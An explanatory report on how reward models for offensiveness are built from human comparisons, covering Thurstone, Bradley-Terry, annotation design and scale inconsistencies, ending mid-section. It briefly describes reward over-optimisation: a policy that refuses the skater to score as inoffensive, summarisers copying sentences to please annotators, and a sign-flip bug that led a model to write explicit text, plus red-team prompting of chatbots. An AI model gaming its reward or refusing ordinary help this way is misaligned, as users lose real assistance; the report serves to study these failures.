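# Reward models for offensiveness and other attributes that people can judge but not define

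## Why offensiveness is learned from human judgements

A reward model for offensiveness is a neural network that gives a text a single score, which is higher for texts that people would find more offensive. Developers build such models because nobody has a formula for offensiveness, but almost anyone can say which of two texts is more offensive. The network learns from thousands of these judgements and can then score texts that no person has judged. Developers use the scores to choose between texts and to compare and train chatbots.

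Suppose a 52-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has just taken up ice skating and asks for advice. One possible reply is "Good for you. Get wrist guards, and book a lesson before you go out alone." Another is "Good for you. At your age I'd get wrist guards, and maybe let someone know where you are." Both give sound advice and contain no rude words, but most readers would quickly judge the second to be slightly more offensive.

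Finding the rule behind that decision is much harder. A ban on mentioning age would also rule out "At your age bones heal more slowly, so wear wrist guards", which a good doctor might say. A ban on jokes about frailty comes closer, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one, which is the kind of judgement the rule was supposed to replace.

Offensiveness is hard to define partly because it depends on context as well as wording. The same remark is ordinary teasing if it comes from a skating partner of fifty-three, and merely puzzling if it is said to a student of twenty. If the woman had asked for a rude send-up of her new hobby, it would be too tame, and a remark she laughs off in private might sting in front of her colleagues. A definition would have to cover who is speaking, about whom, in response to what and in front of which audience, and how to weigh these factors against each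 other. "Text that would offend a reasonable person" covers all of this, but applying it still requires someone to judge what would offend a reasonable person.

Offensiveness also comes in degrees. The skating reply is a little condescending, "nobody wants to watch a pensioner fall over" is worse, and a slur is far worse than either. Any substitute for human judgement has to rank replies in the same order, including the mildly offensive ones.

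The simplest alternative to human judgements is a program that flags any text containing a word from a list. If "fat" is on the list, the program flags the harmless sentence "Trim the fat before you roast the lamb" but misses the insult "I see you've been eating for two again", said to a man. Adding the insult to the list would catch only that sentence.

A classifier does better because it learns from whole texts. Annotators (people recruited to judge texts) label each text in a collection offensive or inoffensive, and a network learns to predict their labels. But an annotator who has to say yes or no will probably call both skating replies inoffensive, and then the labels don't distinguish the kind reply from the condescending one. A stricter annotator calls the condescending reply offensive, which puts it in the same category as the slurs. Most classifiers give a probability instead of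 a yes or no, but this helps only a little. In borderline cases, where annotators disagree, the probability does rise with the degree of offence. When a text is clearly offensive, however, all the annotators say yes, whether the insult is crude or vicious, so the labels don't determine which insult should get the higher probability.

Yes/no questions can also combine several different judgements. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes asking a language model, acting as the rater, a yes/no question about harmfulness, a broader attribute than offensiveness. The rater has to consider whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with something dangerous or illegal, or gives sensitive advice carelessly, and then give a single yes or no. This is a fault of the wording more than of the format, since a comparison question could combine the same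 judgements.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), however, treats toxicity, which is closely related to offensiveness, as a straightforward attribute that a classifier can judge. It reserves comparisons for tasks such as summarising, where quality depends on several factors. Using a classifier seems right for a developer who only wants to stop threats and slurs, since yes/no labels are enough for that. The skating replies look more like the summaries, because neither comes close to a slur, and tone, accuracy, the person addressed and the question she asked all matter together.

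### From ranking crimes to scoring text

Asking people for comparisons is a much older idea than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, set out to measure the seriousness of crimes, a problem much like measuring offensiveness. He paired each of nineteen offences with every other, making 171 pairs, and had 266 students at the University of Chicago underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if they had to.

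He turned these judgements into numbers by treating the level of agreement as a measure of distance. If 90 per cent of people say that crime A is worse than crime B, and only 55 per cent say that B is worse than C, then A and B must be further apart than B and C. He used these percentages to calculate a position for every offence, then checked the positions by using them to predict the votes. They implied that 83 per cent of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent had done so. Some other predictions were off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points.

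Thurstone described what he had measured as seriousness "as judged", and he allowed that the judges might be quite wrong by some objective standard. His scale also had no natural zero. He put the zero at vagrancy because vagrancy came out lowest, so a score of zero did not mean that an offence was harmless. Likewise, an offensiveness score records what a group of people found offensive, and a score of zero does not mean "inoffensive".

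The same year, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone extended the method to any attribute "about which we can think 'more' or 'less'", and called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct". He also thought it safe to pool a group's answers only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of what it was judging. That condition probably holds for handwriting, one of his examples, but often won't for offensiveness.

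In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that reward models now use. In their model, the chance that one item beats another is a logistic function of the difference between the two items' scores. Bradley had come to the subject through taste testing. That September, in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation*, he explained the new statistics to a symposium of biometricians and horticultural scientists at Cornell.

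In their original form, these methods score only the items that people have compared. Thurstone's scale cannot score a twentieth crime until somebody compares it with the others, and a chatbot writes something new nearly every time. A neural network can get round this by computing the score from the item itself. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this approach for Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward). They wanted to train systems towards goals that people can recognise but not specify, such as a backflip. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. One network learned to predict these choices, while another learned to move in ways that the first network scored highly. About an hour of human feedback was enough for the backflip,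 although it was unclear how anyone would write a formula that rewarded one.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method to language models. They trained the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books with text that was "positive and happy" or, in a separate experiment, "vividly descriptive". Neither attribute is much easier to define than offensiveness. Annotators saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases for happiness and 86 per cent for description.

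In the happiness experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a second model on the score of a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. People preferred the model trained on human choices 77 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that asking people directly works better than reusing yes/no labels, but the classifier had learned from product reviews and the task was fiction, so the mismatch may account for much of the gap. Offensiveness was only a minor part of the experiment. The instructions told annotators to treat offensive content as strongly negative, however cheerful it was.

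### The procedure from start to finish

A language model is a program that continues a text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to probabilities learned from a large amount of writing. Given a prompt, such as the skater's question, it produces an output. Because the choice is partly random, the same prompt can lead to the kind reply on one try and the condescending one on the next. The language model that a developer wants to improve is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever determines the next action.

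*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the process into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. For offensiveness, the policy first produces two or more outputs for each prompt in a set. Annotators then compare these outputs in pairs, saying which of the two is more offensive.

The developer then fits the reward model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a network that turns an input and an output into a single number. It is usually also a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that produces a number instead of the next word. Because it starts as a language model, it doesn't have to learn English from a few thousand comparisons. Training uses no definition of offensiveness. It adjusts the network so that the output annotators called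 more offensive gets the higher number in as many comparisons as possible.

Because the reward model receives the prompt along with the output, the score can depend on some of the context. The remark about the skater's age can score lower after a request to be teased than after a plain request for advice. The speaker and the audience affect the score only as far as the text reveals them.

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the policy, say sixteen, and keeps the one with the lowest offensiveness score. This leaves the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning modifies it. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Ziegler and colleagues scored two million outputs in each of their main training runs but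 never had more than 60,000 human labels. Christiano and colleagues say a reward model is needed because paying people to supply every reward would cost far too much.

In this report, a higher score means a more offensive text, so training uses the negative of the score as the reward. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code shows why the sign matters. It flipped the sign of the reward in their happiness experiment. Normally that would have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the term that keeps the policy close to ordinary language, and the text stayed fluent. Annotators had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

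### Ranking, measuring and training

Ranking is the least demanding use of the score. To choose among sixteen replies to the skater, the reward model only has to get their order right, or just the bottom of the order. If it scores every reply about skating two points too high, the choice doesn't change. Filtering is a little harder, because the same error can matter when a developer withholds every text above a fixed score. The developer also has to choose that cut-off, which can't be done from comparisons alone.

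Measuring a system means averaging scores over many outputs, and an average depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Suppose one chatbot is always faintly condescending and another is polite except for one vile reply in a hundred. Which has the worse average depends on how far apart the reward model places "faintly condescending" and "vile". The reward model's errors also have to be unrelated to which system wrote the text. If the reward model scores short replies as ruder than they are, a terse chatbot will look more offensive than it is on every prompt, and testing it on more prompts will only make the wrong result look more certain.

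Training is the hardest of the three, because the texts change in response to the score. Annotators compared outputs of the original policy, but training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores well, which can include kinds of text that no annotator ever compared. To deal with this, Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh judgements of the changing policy's outputs, which made little difference for the two style tasks but mattered for summarising. Even with fresh judgements, the summarising models copied whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles, and annotators preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some annotators were checking mainly for copying, because that is a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate.

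When scores are used only to rank replies, a quirk like that leads to one poor choice at a time, but training on those scores can make it part of how the policy writes. In the worst case, the score keeps improving while people see no improvement or a decline, which researchers call over-optimisation. A policy trained only to be inoffensive could answer the skater with "I'm not able to advise on that." This reply would probably get a very low offensiveness score, even though it wouldn't help her with wrist guards.

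## How the judgements are collected

An annotator who compares replies for offensiveness usually works on a web page that shows a prompt, such as the skater's question, with two replies underneath. The question below them can be as short as "Which reply is more offensive?" The annotator clicks on a reply and moves on to the next pair. Before anyone starts, the developer has to settle several details, each of which can change the answers.

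Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, so they don't have to compare rudeness across different topics. The order of the replies can also affect their choice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators choosing the better of two chatbot replies preferred the second in 41.6 per cent of cases and the first in 36.5 per cent. Stronger models may have written more of the second replies, or people may favour the reply they read last. Shuffling the order doesn't remove that bias, but it prevents the bias from consistently favouring one chatbot.

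The developer also has to decide whether annotators may call a pair equal. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, contrasts a five-point scale that has "about the same" in the middle with an eight-point scale that has no middle and so forces a choice. Wang and colleagues left out the tie because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. That helps with the two skating replies. But two polite recipes for lamb don't differ in offensiveness, so annotators who have to choose will pick at random. Over a few dozen annotators the random choices roughly cancel out, but if only one person sees the pair, the training data will record one recipe as more offensive than the other.

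Pairs picked at random from a well-behaved chatbot's output would contain little offensive text, so researchers look for it deliberately. Searching for slurs finds plenty but misses insults in ordinary words. For *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) instead favoured comments with very negative or agitated vocabulary and chose the rest at random.

Some annotators click carelessly to get through the work faster. To catch them, researchers commonly mix in questions that they have already answered themselves. Hada and colleagues did this for about 5 per cent of their data. They barred anyone who got fewer than 70 per cent of these questions right and threw out all of that person's answers. But when an attribute has no definition, a "right" answer is only one that the researchers agree with. If the test questions include borderline cases, the test will remove people with a different sense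 of what is offensive as well as people who aren't reading.

Wang and colleagues removed individual answers instead of whole annotators. They collected three to five answers for most pairs, kept the three most similar, and dropped the pairs on which those three were still far apart or cancelled each other out. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise is automatic, because the filtering removed disagreements. An outlying answer about which reply is more helpful may well be a slip, but one about which reply is more offensive may come from the only annotator who belongs to the group that the text insults.

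### Why annotators compare texts instead of rating them

An alternative is to show annotators one text at a time and ask them to rate how offensive it is from 1 to 5. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) reports a study in which five annotators rated each tweet this way. Even among tweets whose annotators all agreed on the category, average ratings ranged from 1.60 to 4.80, so ratings capture differences in degree that a yes/no label hides.

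The numbers on a rating scale mean different things to different people. One annotator's 3 is another's 4, and some people avoid the ends of any scale. A coarse scale forces annotators to give unequal texts the same rating, while a fine one overwhelms them. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out that annotators may also reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. Offensiveness ratings are likely to drift toward leniency. Hada and colleagues warn that after several vicious comments, a moderately offensive one may no longer seem offensive at all. An annotator affected this way might rate both skating replies 1, but could still tell that the remark about letting someone know where you are is the worse of the two.

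Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) directly compared the two methods in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. Annotators judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one version, they rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, called best-worst scaling, they saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Both versions used the same total number of answers, about 64,000.

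Nobody knows the true positivity of a term, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested whether best-worst scaling and ratings would each give the same result twice. They split each method's answers at random into two halves, scored every term from each half separately, and correlated the two rankings. This correlation, the split-half reliability, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap is small, but best-worst scaling needed only about 30 per cent as many answers as ratings did to reach 0.95.

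The gap was much wider on awkward phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the figures were 0.79 and 0.17. Some drop is expected because these phrases fall within a narrow band of the scale, so there is less order to recover. But both methods were used on the same phrases, and only the figure for ratings fell so low. This is encouraging for offensiveness, where the hard cases are also close together and depend on phrasing.

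The study also had the same worker rate the same term twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart, for 180 terms. The second rating differed from the first in 37 per cent of cases, by 1.27 points on average. Differences were more common when the gap was longer. Kiritchenko and Mohammad reported no such repeat for the best-worst answers, so this result does not show that comparisons are more consistent than ratings.

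### Ruddit

Hada and colleagues were the first to collect comparisons for offensiveness. They took 6,000 English comments from Reddit, a discussion site. Half came from forums on general topics such as world news, a quarter from a forum for arguing about controversial opinions, and a quarter from randomly chosen forums. Within each group, they selected a third of the comments for having the most negative vocabulary, a third for having the most agitated vocabulary, and a third at random.

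Annotators saw four comments at a time and marked the most and least offensive. The instructions described offensive comments as including abuse, name-calling, hurtful sarcasm and subtler things, and added, "Let your instinct guide you." If none of the four was offensive, annotators still had to pick the most negative or least supportive one. If two seemed equally bad, they could pick either.

Judging comments in sets of four takes much less work than judging every pair separately. If an annotator marks comment A as the most offensive and D as the least, then A must be more offensive than B, C and D, and B and C must both be more offensive than D. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. The five results aren't independent, though, so if the annotator has misread A, three of them may be wrong.

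Thurstone's students could judge all 171 pairs of crimes, but six thousand comments make almost 18 million pairs. Hada and colleagues instead used 12,000 sets of four, arranged so that each comment appeared in eight different sets and no two sets shared more than two comments. B and C may never appear together again, but each is compared with other comments, which helps to place both on the scale. Six annotators judged each set, which gives 48 judgements per comment. The 725 annotators all lived in the United States, and none could do more than about 5 per cent of the work.

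A comment's score is the share of times that annotators marked it as the most offensive, minus the share of times that they marked it as the least offensive. Scores run from −1 to 1. "You look like a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection" contains no swear word but scored 0.438, which corresponds to 21 more "most offensive" marks than "least offensive" ones out of 48. "Truly gave me a smile" scored −0.812.

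To check the scores, Hada and colleagues split the answers to each set of four into two halves, used each half to score all the comments, and correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation over 100 random splits was about 0.88. They conclude that the scores are reliable, which is true in the sense that a similar crowd doing the same task would put the comments in much the same order.

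However, a high correlation doesn't show that the scores measure offensiveness. If most workers had taken "offensive" to mean "disagrees with the last person", the two halves would still have agreed. The instructions made a milder version of this mistake quite likely by equating "most offensive" with "least supportive". A blunt but fair correction is unsupportive without being offensive. The sample questionnaire also shows the four comments without the posts they answered, so a joke between friends and an insult to a stranger could look identical.

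The correlation can miss other errors in the same way. Both halves used the same sets of four, so a comment grouped with unusually mild ones would look too offensive in both. Both halves also came from the same crowd, so the correlation doesn't show how people outside it would judge the comments. Hada and colleagues say that the scores are not the "correct" values and that other groups may find the same comments more or less offensive.

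They also trained networks to predict the scores from the text alone. The best was HateBERT, a language model with extra training on comments from Reddit communities that the site had banned for offensive or hateful content. Its predictions for comments outside its training data correlated with the human scores at 0.89. When the researchers removed every comment that contained a swear word, the correlation was 0.81. The remaining comments covered a narrower range of scores, so the two correlations aren't strictly comparable, but a model that only detected swear words could not have done so well.

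The method works for other attributes that are easier to judge than to define. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) describes using sets of four to get human scores for the intensity of praise, then checking language models' ratings against those scores.

### Comparisons during a hostile conversation

Reddit comments already exist, but someone has to prompt a chatbot to get offensive replies from it. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, an AI company, paid people to do this. The attribute they judged was harmfulness, which covered help with a bank robbery as well as toxic language. The instructions, headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", told workers to get the chatbot to say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things.

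Bai and colleagues collected about 44,000 comparisons for harmfulness. For each comparison, a worker wrote a message and saw two replies, usually from language models with 52 billion parameters. The worker chose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers collected comparisons for helpfulness in separate conversations, so workers didn't have to choose between a rude but useful reply and a polite but useless one.

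The researchers didn't define harmfulness and mostly left workers to follow their own intuitions. Workers could say how strongly they preferred one reply over the other. As another way of dealing with ties, the researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest preference, and they counted the rest equally.

Quality control was unusually loose. Bai and colleagues chose their regular workers by how well they wrote, guessing that people who hold interesting conversations also judge replies well. A second group, whom they used less regularly, mainly handled the hostile conversations. The researchers tried having workers review one another's choices, but workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because their comparisons were harder. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the workers only about 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give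 50 per cent. They call this agreement poor, but they still trained useful models on the data, which suggests that many noisy comparisons can carry a good deal of information.

A more lasting problem is that each conversation tended to get worse, because the worker always continued from the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues wanted this, since it let people trick the chatbot thoroughly, but they later advised anyone training a harmless system to continue from the better reply instead. Data like theirs has many comparisons between a bad reply and a worse one, and few examples of a graceful answer to a provocation. A reward model trained only on such data could probably tell an insult from a threat, but its training data would contain very little that resembles the skater's question.

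### The annotator's reaction or the developer's rule

Annotators can be asked whether a text offends them or whether it breaks a set of rules on offensive language, and the same person can answer yes to one question and no to the other. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach descriptive, because it records what people believe, and the second prescriptive, because it asks people to apply a belief that somebody else has written down. They argue that a developer should choose one deliberately. A researcher studying opinion needs descriptive answers, while a social media company enforcing a policy needs prescriptive ones.

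Their experiment shows how much the choice matters. Sixty annotators, in three groups of twenty, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group had detailed guidelines and answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The third group answered the same question as the second, but had only a short definition of hate speech.

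| What annotators received | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (0 = none, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their own feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition made no real difference. People who had it disagreed as much as people who answered from their own feelings, and on much the same posts. Ruddit's annotators had a broad description and were told to trust their instincts, so their answers are probably close to personal reactions. The same is probably true of the answers from Bai and colleagues' workers.

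Detailed guidelines make annotators consistent, but writing them requires someone to define offensiveness, which collecting judgements was meant to avoid. High agreement shows only that annotators apply a guideline in the same way, and it would be just as high if the guideline got offensiveness wrong. Röttger and colleagues make the best case for guidelines, which is that anyone can read and object to them, whereas a belief spread across hundreds of instinctive answers is hard to see. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) goes further and proposes that annotators record the guideline behind each label, so that critics can trace a bad label to a bad rule.

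Comparisons don't require the descriptive approach, because annotators can compare two replies by following written guidelines instead of their own reactions. Lambert describes the pages of guidance that OpenAI gave to the people who ranked replies for its InstructGPT models. When annotators do rely on their own reactions, disagreement is ambiguous. If two annotators choose different skating replies, one of them may have misread the text, or they may be offended by different things.

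### The case against comparisons

A comparison records which reply is worse, but not by how much. If an annotator says that the condescending skating reply is worse than the kind one, and that a slur is worse than the condescending reply, the two answers look the same in the data. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains only on which reply was judged worse, even when the annotators also said how strongly they felt.

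When many people judge the same pair, Thurstone's method can use their level of agreement to recover some information about the size of the difference. It can't do this when everybody agrees, and everybody will judge both an insult and a death threat more offensive than a recipe. Researchers can measure the difference more directly by asking people how much worse one reply is, then using the answers in training. Wang and colleagues did this with nearly 7,000 pairs of replies. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which the model has to give the better reply the higher score. A model trained only on which reply was better scored 91.5. When they gave "better" twice the weight of "slightly better", and "much better" three times the weight, the score rose to 92.7.

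Their main result gives less support to comparisons. The same annotators had also rated each reply's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and a model trained on those ratings scored 93.0, slightly above either of the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotators' answers. Ratings also have the practical advantage that a model trained on them gives scores with a fixed meaning, such as 4 for "perfectly helpful". The scores of their best comparison-based model ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 and could be interpreted only relative to those of other replies to the same prompt.

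This result weakens the general case for comparisons, but it is weak evidence about offensiveness. The dataset excluded profanity and other unsafe content, so annotators could not grow numb to it, and that numbing is one of the main reasons to distrust ratings of offensive text. Annotators also rated both replies before comparing them, so the ratings and comparisons weren't independent. Comparisons still picked up differences that the ratings missed, since annotators agreed on a preference in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The best model used both ratings and comparisons and scored 93.7, or 94.1 after a further adjustment. Collecting both seems sensible for developers who can afford it.

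Annotators also miss things, and collecting ratings doesn't solve this. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that votes may split evenly because the replies differ little, or because they differ a lot in a way that hurried readers don't notice. A reward model fitted in the usual way treats both cases as a small difference.

Xing shows with a three-item example that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the skater gets three replies. A sounds friendly but hides a cruel joke about her dying on the ice, B is openly rude, and C is kind. A careful reader would rank A as the most offensive and C as the least. When annotators compare A with B, the rudeness of B puts them on their guard, and 60 per cent see that A is worse. When they compare A with C, most take A for another friendly reply, so again only 60 per cent choose A. B and C are easy to tell apart, and 88 per cent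 choose B.

The majority picks the more offensive item in every pair, yet the Bradley-Terry model ranks B as more offensive than A. In the model, gaps between scores add up, so if A is a little worse than B, and B is far worse than C, about 92 per cent of people should choose A over C. Only 60 per cent do. No set of scores can fit all three results, and the best fit puts A below B. Collecting more answers of the same kind would make the scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

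It is less clear whether this happens much in practice. Xing searched data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' replies, for votes that no single set of scores can fit. Such inconsistencies made up 4.2 per cent of the variation, against 2.5 per cent expected from chance. The excess was statistically significant, but it shrank when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce the excess.

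Xing suggests recording how long annotators take. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times contained some information about the size of the difference, while the choices alone contained almost none. Recording times may not expose the cruel joke, though, because an annotator who misses it sees two friendly replies and may hesitate over them as long as over a real tie.

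A more direct remedy is to make people read more carefully. Wang and colleagues did something similar by asking for a written reason with each choice, while Hada and colleagues instead told annotators not to overthink. Which is better depends on what the score is for. If it should predict how people react to a text at first glance, then an insult that most readers miss is less offensive. But the skater may read her reply twice and notice an insult that others miss.

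## How comparisons become a score

Most reward models turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Write s(A) for the offensiveness score of text A. The model assumes that

P(an annotator judges A more offensive than B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). This function turns any number into a probability. If two texts have the same score, the probability is 50 per cent. If A's score is higher by 1, the model predicts that 73 per cent of annotators will pick A, and gaps of 2 and 3 give 88 and 95 per cent. A gap of −1 gives 27 per cent, since whoever doesn't pick B picks A.

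A one-point difference in score gives odds of 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and each further point multiplies the odds by the same 2.7 (the number e). The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change them. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine which score should count as zero.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about annotators that the formula requires. It assumes that every text has one true score, and that an annotator comparing two texts perceives each score with some personal error and picks the text that seems worse. If the difference between the annotator's two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier ends than the normal one, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. A normal distribution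 gives Thurstone's model instead. The two curves are so similar that the choice between them hardly matters, but the assumption of a single true score matters far more because it treats every disagreement between annotators as error.

### The loss and one training step

Suppose the training data contain n comparisons, and in comparison i the annotator judged text Aᵢ more offensive than text Bᵢ. For any set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each answer. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole dataset, and training looks for the scores that make it as high as possible. A product of thousands of probabilities is too small to handle conveniently, so developers take its logarithm, divide by n and flip the sign, which makes lower values better:

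loss = −(1/n) × Σ log σ(s(Aᵢ) − s(Bᵢ)).

If the model gave a probability of 88 per cent to the answer that the annotator chose, that comparison adds 0.13 to the sum. At 50 per cent it adds 0.69, and at 12 per cent it adds 2.12, so confident mistakes add the most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes/no outcomes, applied to score differences.

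Training lowers the loss in many small steps. If an annotator picked A over B and the model had given that answer probability p, the derivative of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to s(A) and +(1 − p) with respect to s(B). A step therefore pushes A's score up and B's down by the same amount, and the push is stronger the lower p was. If p was 0.88, the push has size 0.12. If p was 0.12, it has size 0.88, about seven times as strong.

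The scores settle where these pushes cancel. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, then 73 comparisons push the scores apart with strength 1 − p, and 27 push them together with strength p. The pushes cancel when 73 × (1 − p) = 27 × p, which happens at p = 0.73. The gap between the scores is then the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99.

If all 100 annotators pick A, as they would if A were a death threat and B a recipe, every training step widens the gap between their scores, because a larger gap always fits the votes better. The final gap then depends on when the developer stops training and on what the model has learned from other comparisons.

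### Scoring texts that nobody has compared

The simplest way to use the formula is to keep a table with one score for each text and adjust the scores until the loss stops falling. This works well for Chatbot Arena, where the table scores chatbots instead of texts. In the data Sun and colleagues describe, 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each.

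In data for reward models, each text usually appears in only one comparison, so 10,000 texts give 5,000 comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that this is far too few to fit a table with a separate score for each text, because the number of comparisons needed grows faster than the number of texts. Such a table would put the preferred text in each pair above the other by an unlimited amount, but could not show how either compares with a third. It would also have no score for a new text.

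In 1973, Springall proposed a solution, which was to calculate each item's score from its measured features. For offensiveness, the features might be the number of swear words, whether the reply mentions age, and whether it suggests that the reader will need rescuing. The score is a weighted sum of these features, and training adjusts the weights instead of individual scores. If annotators judge "maybe let someone know where you are" to be worse than "book a lesson", training raises the weight on needing rescue, which also raises the score of every other reply with that feature.

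A neural network does the same without a list of features. It converts the prompt and the reply into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the score from that. Each training step changes each weight in proportion to 1 − p times the difference between the weight's effect on s(A) and its effect on s(B). Any effect that is the same for both texts cancels out. Both skating replies recommend wrist guards, so comparing them has almost no effect on how the network scores advice about wrist guards.

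Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, the gaps between a network's scores approach the true gaps over most of the range of texts. Their proof assumes that the embedding contains whatever determines the true score, and that the true score changes smoothly as the embedding changes. Both assumptions are doubtful for offensiveness. "Good for you" can be sincere or sarcastic, and if the embedding is nearly the same in both cases, the scores will be too.

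### Three replies that don't fit on one scale

Suppose 100 annotators compare two new replies to the skater, A and B, and 73 judge A more offensive. Another 100 compare B with a third reply, C, and 73 judge B more offensive. Each gap in score is about 0.995. Adding the gaps puts A about 1.99 above C, so the model predicts that about 88 of 100 annotators would judge A more offensive than C, even if nobody has compared them.

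Now suppose that 100 annotators do compare A with C, and only 60 pick A. Chance would rarely produce a mismatch this large. No three scores predict 73, 73 and 60, so training finds the closest fit. That fit has gaps of about 0.46 and predicts 61, 61 and 72, each about 12 points off. Annotators picked A in 73 + 60 = 133 of its 200 comparisons, and the fitted scores also predict 61 + 72 = 133. A's score stops moving when these two totals match, because the pushes up and down cancel.

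The scores also still rank A above B and B above C, in line with all three majorities. A developer can therefore use them to pick C as the least offensive of the three replies, but will get the wrong answer by using the gaps between scores to measure how much more offensive one chatbot is than another.

Annotators can produce such results without being careless. Suppose that each reply offends in three ways, to different degrees:

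| Reply | Swearing | Talking down to her | Mocking her weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Most people go by whatever difference stands out. The swearing stands out between A and B, so most pick A. The talking down stands out between B and C, so most pick B. The mockery should stand out between A and C, because it is much worse in C. But if the mockery is subtle, many annotators will miss it and pick A, which is slightly worse in both of the other ways. A 60 to 40 split is then quite plausible.

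If the mockery is easier to spot, 73 annotators might pick C as worse than A. The majorities then form a cycle, with A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Each reply is picked in 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, even though a clear majority of annotators agreed on each one.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also explains that cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Statisticians call such judgements intransitive. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites examples from animal dominance, competitive games and human choice, including 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky. It proposes adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model for the cyclic part of the results. Another approach, which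 *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* credits to Munos and colleagues, drops the single score and treats choosing outputs as a two-player game in which one output competes against another. This can represent cycles, but a developer who wants to average offensiveness over a thousand replies still needs one number for each reply.

Xing gives an exact test for whether a single scale can fit a set of results. The test converts each result into log odds, the logarithm of the odds, and adds these up around every loop of comparisons. A step against the loop's direction counts as negative. A single scale fits only if every loop adds up to zero. With results of 73%, 73% and 60%, the sum is 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.41 = 1.57, so no single scale can fit.

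The Chatbot Arena votes failed this test by very little. A yes/no answer can carry at most 1 bit, and Xing found that the best single scale lost about 0.0034 bits per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after allowing for chance. This is reassuring about overall quality, which is what people judge there, but it is weaker evidence about offensiveness. Pooling votes from many prompts could also hide cycles among individual replies.

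Developers can't easily run this test on ordinary reward-model data. If each reply appears in only one comparison, the data contain no loops to add up. To check for cycles in offensiveness, developers would have to choose sets of three replies and pay many people to judge all three pairs in each set.

### The closest fit depends on which pairs people compared

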